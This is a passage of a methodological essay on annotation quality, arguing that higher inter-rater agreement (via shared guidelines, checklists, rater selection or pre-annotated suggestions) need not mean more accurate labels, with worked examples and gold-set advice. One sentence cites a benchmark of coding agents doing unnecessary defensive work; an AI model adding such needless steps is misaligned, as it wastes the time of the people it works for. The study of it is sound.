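| Both using pair 1's guideline | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
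| Both using pair 2's guideline | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using each of these guidelines | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guideline, average for pairs 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for pairs 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Sharing a guideline made little difference to agreement on appropriateness in pairs 3 to 6, but more to agreement on humanlikeness. Even with a shared guideline, most of the agreement figures are far below 0.7, so the written rules apparently didn't convey much of what the researchers had settled in discussion.

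Workers using pair 2's guideline, which included a sentence count, agreed more about information than workers using pair 1's, as the shared-cue model would predict. But they also agreed more about the other two qualities, where length played no part. Only three workers had qualified for pair 1's guideline and four for pair 2's, so the difference may be unrelated to counting sentences.

Pair 4's guideline produced the highest agreement on information (0.54) and humanlikeness (0.56), probably because it almost merged the questions about appropriateness, information and humanlikeness into one. The guideline listed cases, such as a reply that makes sense but adds nothing new, and fixed the scores for appropriateness and information together. It used similar cases for humanlikeness. As a result, the average scores for the three qualities differed by little more than half a point for any source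 of replies. In pair 3's ratings, by contrast, GPT-3 averaged 4.75 for appropriateness and 2.77 for information.

The experiment shows that a careful team can reach high agreement on labels that another careful team would not reproduce. It can't show which team was right, because there were no reference labels. It also doesn't show that the push for agreement increased disagreement between pairs. The pairs were told to talk before labelling anything, so there is no figure for agreement between pairs before discussion.

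### Selecting the raters

A team can also keep the same guidelines and change who labels. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably judge summaries. The study began with 200 experienced workers, who each judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. Sixty-two failed an attention check, which told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 passed the check and matched the researchers' own answers with at most one mistake. The researchers invited them to do about another hour of rating, and 12 finished.

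The later test used a different task, in which workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in each of two summaries also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 selected workers completed it, and their alpha was 0.534. Among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection, alpha was 0.080, barely better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues also compared scores on 50 randomly chosen questions with experts' judgments. The correlation between the selected workers' median scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. This interval is too wide to show whether the selected workers, who agreed with one another, could predict expert opinion, because it includes a fairly strong positive correlation as well as none. Fifty independent items would normally give an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31. The reported interval is about as wide as one would expect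 from ten items, so the comparison seems to contain less information than its sample size suggests.

It is unclear whether these workers' scores tracked the experts'. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that their selection does not guarantee correct labels. The experts' scores were at least predictable, since GPT-4's scores correlated with them at 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96). The experts' alpha was 0.52, slightly lower than the selected workers'.

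The team also recruited eight workers through CloudResearch, a platform that helps researchers find good annotators. These workers had an alpha of 0.513, and their scores correlated significantly with those of the selected workers. The two groups were recruited differently, so they were responding to something in common. This could have been the real overlap between the summaries, which the experts may have weighed differently, or a cue such as length. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary any cue while holding the information constant.

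The team also filtered the 276 unselected workers afterwards, using MACE, a statistical method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates each worker's competence from the labels alone. As they raised the competence threshold, alpha rose from 0.380 to 0.754. The strictest setting kept 7.6% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 tasks with no labels. The correlation with experts was 0.10, with an interval nearly as wide as before. As with the NVIDIA team's filter, dropping the people who disagreed would have raised agreement even if they were right.

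*LongEval* (2023), a study of how people check long summaries for accuracy, reports a clearer success. The researchers deliberately altered summaries, so they knew which ones contained errors. Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records spotted the errors with 62% accuracy and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through the site Upwork, reached 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.71.

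These numbers are close to what we would expect if raters made mistakes independently. If half the items contain errors and all raters are equally accurate, kappa should be about $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is accuracy. That gives 0.06 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. The observed values are a little higher, perhaps because some errors were hard for everyone to see. Most of the rise in kappa plausibly reflects better judgment, but that conclusion depends on knowing the raters' accuracy. The two groups also differed in many ways, including hiring site and experience.

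### When the crowd agrees more than the experts

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers and experts rate the same summaries under the same instructions. Sixteen models each summarised the same 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three people who had written papers on summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

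The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts' first round, so a team choosing raters by agreement would have picked the crowd workers. But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. *HaRiM+* (2022), a later paper on scoring summaries automatically, plotted the same data and also found no apparent relation.

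Two of the examples show how the experts and the crowd workers differed. One article described a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. A garbled summary implied that the tourist who filmed the fall had slipped, and stated that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, but the crowd gave it 3.4. Another summary was accurate but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and full marks for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. Crowd workers tended to give similar scores for all four qualities, which suggests that they were rating a general impression.

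A near-zero correlation doesn't by itself prove that the crowd was wrong. The experts scored most of the models above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, which left little variation for the crowd's scores to match. The examples favour the experts, since anyone can check the errors against the article, but the examples were hand-picked.

In a second round, the experts re-examined scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They could see each other's scores while doing this. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the group's average, and they asked the experts to remain critical. Some of the changes probably corrected simple mistakes, but the rise in alpha can't show how many, because adopting a colleague's score raises it just as much.

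Later work has nonetheless treated the rise in agreement as a reason to trust the ratings. *HaRiM+* cites the experts' improved agreement to justify using their scores and ignoring the crowd's. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used a similar procedure with three raters who judged summaries of product reviews. The raters discussed any ratings that differed by two or more points until the gap was one point or less, and average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86. This procedure nearly guarantees a rise because it requires raters to resolve their largest disagreements. Testing whether the raters had learned anything would require them to rate new items without discussion.

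### Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no checks

Many recent protocols replace one broad score with a checklist. The usual argument is that people may disagree about whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4, but will agree about whether it mentions a particular fact. Checklists are now common enough that *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library for evaluating text with language models, offers ten ready-made configurations based on published methods. It presents yes-or-no answers as a way to avoid the subjectivity of rating scales.

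Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, applied the idea to human raters. They divided a reference summary into short facts, which they call atomic content units. For the palace story, one fact might be that the guard slipped on a manhole cover and another that a tourist filmed it. Crowd workers then marked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. The score is the share of facts found, so a summary with six of eight facts scores 0.75.

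Alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.66 in an earlier dataset and 0.49 for the crowd workers in *SummEval*, but those datasets used different workers and summaries. Liu and colleagues also had the same pool of workers rate whole summaries from 1 to 5 under three other protocols, which gives a more useful comparison. The correlations in the table use the average scores of 12 summarisation systems.

| What the workers did | Alpha | Correlation with summary length | Correlation with the fact-based score |
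|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the summary without seeing the article | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Rated how well it covered the article | 0.22 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
| Rated its similarity to the reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 | 0.76 |
| Checked for individual facts | 0.76 | −0.30 | |

Among the protocols that used whole-summary ratings, agreement was highest when workers could not see the article. These workers could not tell what a summary had left out or got wrong, and they favoured the systems that wrote longer summaries. This nearly fits the shared-cue model, except that the workers were asked only for their preference and so were not failing at their task.

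The second row is more worrying. Those workers had the article and were supposed to judge coverage, but their average scores for the 12 systems correlated at 0.93 with scores given without it. Among four workers examined individually, a worker's scores with the article correlated more strongly with that worker's own scores without it (0.40 on average) than with other workers' scores with it (0.19). Having the article seems to have changed their judgments surprisingly little.

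The fact-based protocol did much better on agreement, and since the workers came from the same pool, most of the gain probably came from the protocol. Two things complicate the claim that it was also more valid. The first is the weak correlation with length. A longer summary has room for more facts, and the raw scores did favour long summaries. Liu and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the score of any summary longer than the reference by

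$$e^{(1 - L/L_{\text{ref}})/c},$$

where $L$ and $L_{\text{ref}}$ are the two lengths in words. They chose the constant $c$ so that scores and length would no longer be correlated in their data. The low figure in the table is therefore partly a result of the adjustment, and can't count as independent evidence that workers ignored length.

The protocol also assumes that the reference summary contains the right facts. In *SummEval*, which drew on the same collection of news articles, experts gave the reference summaries 3.77 for relevance and gave 4.14 to summaries that just copied an article's first three sentences. Some references included links and clickbait. If a reference is poor, workers can agree perfectly that a summary lacks one of its facts, and the summary will lose marks for leaving out something unimportant.

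This affects how to interpret GPT-3's results in a separate comparison of four models. GPT-3 had the highest rating when workers judged coverage of the article, but the lowest fact-based score. The checklist may have removed a bias towards GPT-3's style, or it may have given good summaries low scores for differing from the reference. Length doesn't explain why GPT-3 had a higher coverage rating than BART, an older model, because their summaries were equally long on average.

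### Checklists for language models that judge

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested checklists on language models acting as judges. In the usual method, G-Eval, a model scores a text for a quality such as fluency on a scale like 1 to 5. In *CheckEval*, the model answers about 25 yes-or-no questions per quality, such as whether every word is spelled correctly, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. People wrote the first questions and a language model added variations.

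Across 12 models, agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on the *SummEval* summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on a set of chatbot conversations. The researchers tested validity separately by correlating the models' scores with existing human ratings. Averaged over the 12 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.48 to about 0.55 for conversations. Results for individual models varied widely. GPT-4o improved from 0.32 to 0.50 on summaries, GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, and Mistral-Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47 on conversations.

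So validity improved, but much less than agreement did. One likely reason is that some of the earlier disagreement was harmless. If one judge scores three summaries 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores never match, but they rank the summaries identically. When scoring summaries with G-Eval, the three largest open models had an alpha of only 0.05, although each model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.40 or more. A protocol can raise agreement considerably by making judges equally strict, without making them better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

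The change in answer format could also have raised agreement, because two options leave less room to differ than five. The researchers checked this by converting G-Eval's scores into two categories. G-Eval's agreement improved, but a large gap remained, so the format explains only part of the difference.

Checklists can also inflate agreement figures. Suppose half the questions almost always deserve a "yes" and the other half a "no". Two judges who learn this can answer without reading the text and still agree on nearly everything. If a team pools all the answers before calculating kappa, chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is close to 1. Calculating kappa separately for each question avoids this, because agreement on a constant answer then counts as chance agreement.

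There is less evidence about people using these checklists. In *CheckEval*, three people answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries, about 10,000 questions each, and reached a respectable kappa of 0.53. But no comparison group rated the same summaries on an ordinary scale, so this doesn't show that the checklist raised agreement. In a test with 20 summaries, people's checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the expert ratings from *SummEval*. Those experts had seen one another's scores before settling on their final ones.

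A weaker correlation with human ratings doesn't always count against a checklist. For low-quality summaries, *CheckEval*'s checklist matched human fluency scores less well than G-Eval did. *CheckEval* suggests that the human raters often judged general readability, although their instructions defined fluency by grammar and formatting. If so, the checklist may have followed the definition more closely than the raters did.

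*LMUnit* (2024), which scores responses against short written tests, describes a study in which 15 of 16 researchers and engineers were interested in using such tests in future. This is evidence that developers find the method useful, but not that it makes labels more accurate.

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) illustrates how easily a checklist can get too much credit for agreement between raters. The paper presents a simulated patient for medical students to practise on. Pairs of human raters scored 12 conversations for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and their agreement was close to zero on all three. A language model and human evaluators agreed moderately on a checklist-style exam score, with an intraclass correlation of 0.41 over 67 conversations. This measure is near 1 when raters' scores nearly match and near 0 when they don't reliably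 distinguish the items. Leaving out the more complicated exam stations raised it to 0.85.

The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the model is more reliable on checklists than on language quality. But the near-zero figures measure agreement between people, and the higher ones measure agreement between people and a model, on different conversations and different qualities. If all 12 conversations were about equally fluent, the human figure would be near zero even for careful raters, because there would be no real differences to detect. To isolate the effect of the checklist, the same raters would have to score comparable conversations in both formats, and someone would have to establish separately which scores were right.

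## Experiments in which raters see a suggested answer

Many teams now use pre-annotation, in which a program or language model labels each item first and raters then approve or change the label. This often saves time. It can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment, because two raters who correct the same draft start from the same answers. They disagree only where one changes a label and the other keeps it or chooses a different one, so an error that both overlook counts as agreement.

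A suggested label can influence even careful raters. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to move towards a value they have already seen. A rater who would have chosen another label from scratch may accept the suggested one as good enough.

A small model shows how misleading agreement becomes. Suppose a share $e$ of the suggestions is wrong. Raters leave correct suggestions alone, and each rater independently notices and fixes a share $c$ of the wrong ones. Then

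$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e(1-c), \qquad \text{agreement} = 1 - 2e\,c(1-c).$$

With $e$ at 15%, raters who catch a fifth of the errors label 88% of items correctly and raters who catch four fifths label 97% correctly, but agreement within each group is the same, at 95.2%. Agreement is lowest, at 92.5%, when raters catch half the errors, so training careless raters to catch half instead of a fifth would lower agreement.

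Raters who work from scratch, are right on 90% of items and rarely make the same mistake agree on about 81% of items. If the same raters see the suggested answers and catch only a fifth of the errors in them, agreement rises to 95% but accuracy falls to 88%.

### Correcting a parser's output

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether experienced raters lean towards a draft from a parser, a program that labels grammar automatically. For each word in an English sentence, raters gave its part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and its relation to that head. In "Anna reads books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object.

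The raters were five students who had trained for two months and then spent five months on similar work. For each of 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by learners of English, the team randomly assigned the students different jobs. One annotated the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed that annotation. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers didn't know where a draft came from, and they had to delete a marker beside every word they approved, which made it harder to skip one.

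This gave three reference versions of every sentence. The researchers scored both parsers against each version by the percentage of words with the right head and relation.

| Reference version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers did equally well against the human-based reference, but each looked clearly better when the reference came from its own output. Each also gained two or three points when the reference came from the other parser's output. The two parsers make some of the same choices, and reviewers had left many of those unchanged.

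Some of these choices could have been acceptable alternatives, so the fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the human-based labels 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the parser and label type. The preference was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons.

The loss of quality was fairly small. The human-based and Turbo-based versions had different heads for 444 words, and judges chose the human-based one for 64% of them. If the judges were always right, the human-based version had about 124 more correct heads, or 1.8% of all words. Anchoring had a larger effect on Turbo's measured accuracy on heads, which was 4.6 points higher when scored against its own corrected output than against the human-based version.

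Most of the loss in label quality came from choices that only one parser had made. When a reviewer approved one of these, judges preferred the human-based label in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had made the same choice, judges preferred the human-based label in only 52% of cases for parts of speech and relations, but in 58% for heads. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that raters review the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

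The comparison slightly favours the human-based version, because two people worked on it and only one person corrected each parser's output. The second person changed the head or relation of about 5% of words, so some of the judges' preference for that version may be due to those changes. The changes don't explain why each parser scored best on its own corrected output.

The study also measures agreement only between people who started from scratch, on 300 newspaper sentences. Two students agreed on the head and relation of 88.3% of words, and on 90.3% after two others had each reviewed one of the versions. This rise is more convincing than most because neither reviewer saw the version the other was correcting. For the effect of suggestions, the paper cites a 1993 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, in which agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when annotators started from scratch and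 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Marcus and colleagues also found the corrected labels to be more accurate, so the two studies together don't show agreement rising while quality falls on the same task.

### The Czech experiment

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, ran a similar comparison on Czech and came to a more positive view of suggestions. Four annotators worked in two pairs. On each text, one pair corrected a parser's output while the other annotated from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles for other texts. The people who had set the guidelines then settled every disagreement among the four annotations to create the reference version.

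When annotators had no other aids, they chose the right head for 96.5% of words with or without suggestions. They got both head and relation right for 95.0% of words with suggestions and 94.5% without, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. Kappa for the relations was 0.99 with suggestions and 0.96 without. Across all conditions, annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as working with suggestions. The suggestions saved a lot of time without visibly harming or clearly improving quality.

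The different result is most likely due to a better parser. In an earlier test on similar text, the Czech parser got the head and relation right for 91% of words, compared with 82% for the English parsers on the human-based version. Its accuracy was somewhat lower in the experiment because the team had changed some rules, but the annotators probably still had far fewer errors to catch. The Czech study also compared annotations made by one person under each condition, with no extra review for those made from scratch. The learners' mistakes in the English essays are a less likely explanation, because Berzak and colleagues found the same pattern after correcting the sentences.

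The Czech figures still suggest some anchoring. Annotators who started from scratch gave the wrong relation to about 2.1% of the words whose heads they had right. If their mistakes were unrelated, two of them would disagree on about 4% of relations, which is almost exactly the disagreement that a kappa of 0.96 implies here. With suggestions, the error rate was about 1.6%, so unrelated mistakes would produce about 3% disagreement, but the kappa of 0.99 implies only 1%. These numbers suggest that the two annotators shared roughly two thirds of their remaining relation errors, most likely because the parser had made them first. The estimate is rough because the published kappas have only two decimals.

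### Suggestions from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task with much more room for interpretation than labelling grammar, which has detailed rules. Crowd workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends, applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, either in a list or already highlighted on the form.

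All five workers applied only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they didn't see the suggestions, and 38% when the form highlighted them. A majority applied 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. These figures cover only the labels that GPT-4 proposed, so they aren't a full measure of agreement, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions inherently raise measures of agreement.

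The labels also changed. Unaided workers marked 4 excerpts as describing vaccine decisions based on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list marked 19. A health department using the labels to find out why people got vaccinated would reach different conclusions depending on the protocol.

GPT-4 also looked much better when the researchers tested it against the assisted labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The score of Meta's model Llama also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers had seen Llama's suggestions.

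These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Someone choosing among 20 labels can easily miss one that applies, and a suggestion may help them notice it. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the unaided workers. The models may have identified the same real themes or made the same errors, and the experiment had no independent standard to determine which. Workers felt more confident with suggestions but weren't faster.

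*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) describes a study with several outside checks. Professional translators marked errors in German translations, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already highlighted possible errors.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
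| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement on the scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on scores calculated from the marked errors | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with other experts' annotations | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The researchers attribute the large rise in the fourth row to the highlights that everyone received. They trust the scores in the third row more, because the translators chose these themselves. But the translators chose them after seeing the same highlights, and their average score was five points lower with the tool, so these scores may be anchored too.

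The last row is better evidence that the tool really helped, since the other experts had not used it. The rows use different kinds of correlation, so the sizes of the two gains can't be compared directly. The researchers also inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unhighlighted. Translators with suggestions marked the nonsense more often than those without them (71% against 56%), but were less likely to score the damaged translation below the original (76% against 86%). Both the tool and the assisted translators ranked GPT-4's own translations first, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the same model as the tool.

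### Keeping a group without suggestions

To learn whether suggestions help, a team needs some raters who don't see them, and it learns most by separating the items where the suggestion was right from those where it was wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues did this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), with raters who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. Its verdicts matched reference labels from high-quality human raters on 60.5% of these sentences.

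One group saw the search results and quotations that the AI fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters. Raters who follow a verdict whether or not it is right will tend to agree with one another, so a team that judged the protocol by agreement would probably have chosen to show the verdict.

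The effect also changed with practice. In a later round, the raters had improved at the task, and seeing only the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the full output, including the verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A team that tests suggestions on new raters may need to test again once those raters are experienced.

A comparison group that sees no suggestions is less informative when nobody knows the right answers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments and agreed 70% to 80% of the time. Without the model's labels, agreement dropped only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. The small drop suggests that anchoring was mild, but two people and a few dozen texts are weak evidence, and the comparison can't show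 which labels were more accurate.

Another option is to hide the model's answers until people have given their own. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a test set for identifying attributes of speakers from text, first labelled the items without seeing model outputs. The team had used a model to choose many of the items, favouring those where its answers differed from the existing labels. The set is therefore unusually difficult, and agreement on it isn't comparable with agreement on a random sample.

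### Showing wrong suggestions on purpose

Researchers can test directly whether raters check what they approve by showing them deliberately wrong suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the suggested figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the rules about which figures to count.

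On an error of this last kind, two workers chosen at random would both approve the wrong figure about 48% of the time and both reject it about 10% of the time. They would agree in more than half of cases, usually on the wrong answer. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when raters see the same suggestions.

However, this study had no group without suggestions, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't separate the effect of anchoring from that of difficulty. One result points towards difficulty, because it shows that workers weren't approving every suggestion. Only 21% of them accepted the suggested figure for a table that required specialist knowledge, even though the figure was correct.

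An unaided comparison is also needed when language models do the judging. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 saw wrong scores from an earlier evaluation. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It gave the same wrong answer as the earlier evaluation 18.7% of the time, compared with 11.4% when it hadn't seen that answer, so the suggestion raised the rate by about seven points. With an added warning, there was no estimated loss of accuracy, though the uncertainty was about five points either way. The test involved one model and one task, and it doesn't show whether a warning would work on people.

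Averages can hide a few raters who approve almost any suggestion. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) added false error marks to translations and asked professional translators to revise the annotations. The translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The median translator left a smaller share in both cases, but one left 79%. A team that has results for each rater could retrain that person or remove their labels, and still show suggestions to everyone else.

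### Giving raters different suggestions

If two raters see different suggestions, they can't agree just by both accepting the same one. In the model at the start of this section, two careless raters who shared a set of suggestions agreed on 95.2% of items, as did two careful raters. If each rater instead got a separate set, with errors in unrelated places, careless raters (right on 88% of items) would agree on about 0.88 × 0.88 = 77%, while careful raters (right on 97%) would still agree on about 94%. The team can therefore detect anchoring from the drop in agreement, without knowing any of the right answers.

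Riley and colleagues also used this design. Two translators each revised error marks from a different AI system, and the researchers scored the overlap between the final marks from 0 to 1.

| Annotations compared | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Two translators, both from scratch | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| One from scratch, one revising an AI's marks | 0.330 to 0.352 | 0.383 to 0.411 |
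| Both revising marks from different AIs | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| One from scratch, one revising their own earlier marks | 0.337 | 0.384 |

The second row is the most useful because it compares translators who revised an AI's marks with translators who worked from scratch. Those who worked from scratch saw no suggestions, so a shared anchor can't explain the higher agreement. Three of the four comparisons of this kind also showed a gain on a second measure, which compared how translators ranked the translations.

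The AI's marks may not explain all of the increase in agreement, though. The translators who revised them had already annotated the same texts from scratch, and the last row shows that revising one's own marks raised agreement by a similar amount. Much of the benefit could therefore have come from looking at the text twice. A cleaner test would give the AI's marks to translators who had never seen the texts.

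Giving raters different suggestions also works as a test only to the extent that the suggestions contain different errors. Two AI systems can make the same mistake, as the English parsers did, and raters who leave it uncorrected will still agree. If a team can produce only one set of suggestions, it can change some of them at random for each rater and check how often raters keep the altered labels.

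## Comparing labels with expert judgments

The researchers in the fact-checking experiment had a reference label for each of Gemini's sentences, so they could show that a wrong verdict misled raters. A team can check its protocol in the same way with a gold set, a sample of items with reference labels from experts. The team counts how often raters match those labels under the old protocol and under the new one. A shortcut that raters share does not raise their match rate unless the experts take it too.

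### Building a gold set

If a team picks gold items because they are interesting or easy to settle, accuracy on them may differ a lot from accuracy on the ordinary workload. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that an unrepresentative gold set will systematically miss problems. A random sample of the workload avoids this. If some kinds of item are rare, the team can sample each kind separately and weight the results by each kind's share of the workload.

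*VIRA-Bench* (2026) audited its 1,322 multiple-choice questions about tutoring videos by having three experts check 360 of them. The team drew 300 of these at random, sampling within each question type, and chose the other 60 because they looked risky. The experts removed 4 questions, an error rate of 1.1% (95% interval 0.4% to 2.8%), and the team inferred that the full set contains fewer than 37 faulty questions. This calculation treats the 60 risky questions as part of the random sample, which probably makes the estimate too high, a safer error than making it too low.

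Two or more experts then label each item without seeing one another's answers. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work. Two experts who had not helped build its tasks labelled the agents' records. Each wrote down a label, the evidence for it and a short reason, without seeing the automatic judge's prediction. They then compared what they had written and discussed every difference until they agreed.

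Written reasons make adjudication easier. Suppose two experts disagree about the leap-year answers. One writes that 1900 isn't divisible by 400, and the other writes that response A is more thorough. An adjudicator can look up the rule and settle the disagreement, which would not be possible with only the experts' votes.

Experts can settle their disagreements by discussion with little effort, but the more senior or more stubborn one may prevail. Thomas and colleagues warn that resolving disagreements by consensus can erase legitimate ambiguity, and they ask researchers to report how they resolved them. A third person can also adjudicate. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts wrote the standards, and a largely separate group, including tenured scholars and journalists with decades on one beat, applied them to model responses. A senior expert settled each disputed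 item, and the team revised the protocol when the same dispute kept recurring. Items that prompted a revision can't fairly test it, so the revised protocol needs to be tested on new gold items.

The gold items also have to look like ordinary work. Raters who recognise a test item may take more care over it, and their accuracy on the gold items will then overstate their usual accuracy.

Many reference sets in medicine are less thorough than this, even though the practice is older there. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging software. Of these, 17% had one labeller, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more, while the number was not reported for the rest. About a quarter of the papers in *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) relied on a single expert, which the survey calls problematic because experts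 often disagree on all but the most trivial tasks.

### Experts who see an earlier label

A team could save expert time by showing experts the crowd's label and asking them to correct it. But the experts may lean towards that label, as raters do with suggestions from a program.

Joann Elmore and colleagues tested how a previous doctor's diagnosis affects a pathologist's own in a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). According to UCLA Health, 149 pathologists each interpreted a set of 18 skin biopsies in two phases. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that participants shifted towards the earlier diagnosis, whether it was more or less severe, and that it drew them away from correct answers. The effect was similar among those who had described themselves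 as "not at all influenced" by earlier diagnoses. Elmore and colleagues advise withholding the first opinion from anyone who is meant to give an independent second one.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that blind labelling, where people named the object in an image without seeing a proposed answer, took about twice as long as confirming or rejecting a proposal, and was considered too expensive at scale. The extra time is better spent on a gold set of a few hundred items than on a training set of many thousands.

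Another way to save expert time is to adjudicate only the items on which two sources disagree, although if both make the same mistake, it becomes part of the reference. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) had one of its authors relabel the cases where crowd and expert labels disagreed. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* similarly accepted the shared grade when an algorithm and a human grader agreed on an image that no specialist had adjudicated.

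For example, suppose there are two possible labels, the crowd is right on 70% of items and the expert on 90%, and an adjudicator settles every dispute correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 3% of items, and the crowd appears 73% accurate. If the crowd also makes every mistake the expert makes, the crowd appears 80% accurate and the expert appears perfect.

### Items on which experts disagree

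Some teams drop the items on which their experts disagree. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had given different labels for responsibility or blame. The paper acknowledges that the remaining questions represent only cases on which experts agree. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a stricter rule. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), it includes a question only if two independent experts both answer it correctly. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but excludes questions that a competent expert gets wrong.

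The items left after dropping those with low agreement are easier than average. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of outputs and rated their own certainty. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) likewise found that examples that were easy for language models had consistently high human agreement. It was unclear whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a rule that drops them all does not distinguish between these cases.

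An easier gold set can hide an improvement. Suppose 60% of a team's items are easy and 40% are hard. A new protocol leaves accuracy on easy items at 90% but raises it from 50% to 65% on hard ones, so overall accuracy rises from 74% to 80%. Experts agree on 95% of the easy items and half of the hard ones. If the team keeps only the agreed items, hard items make up 26% of the gold set, and measured accuracy rises from about 80% to 84%. The gain is then 3.9 points instead of 6, and the team would need more than twice as many items to detect it.

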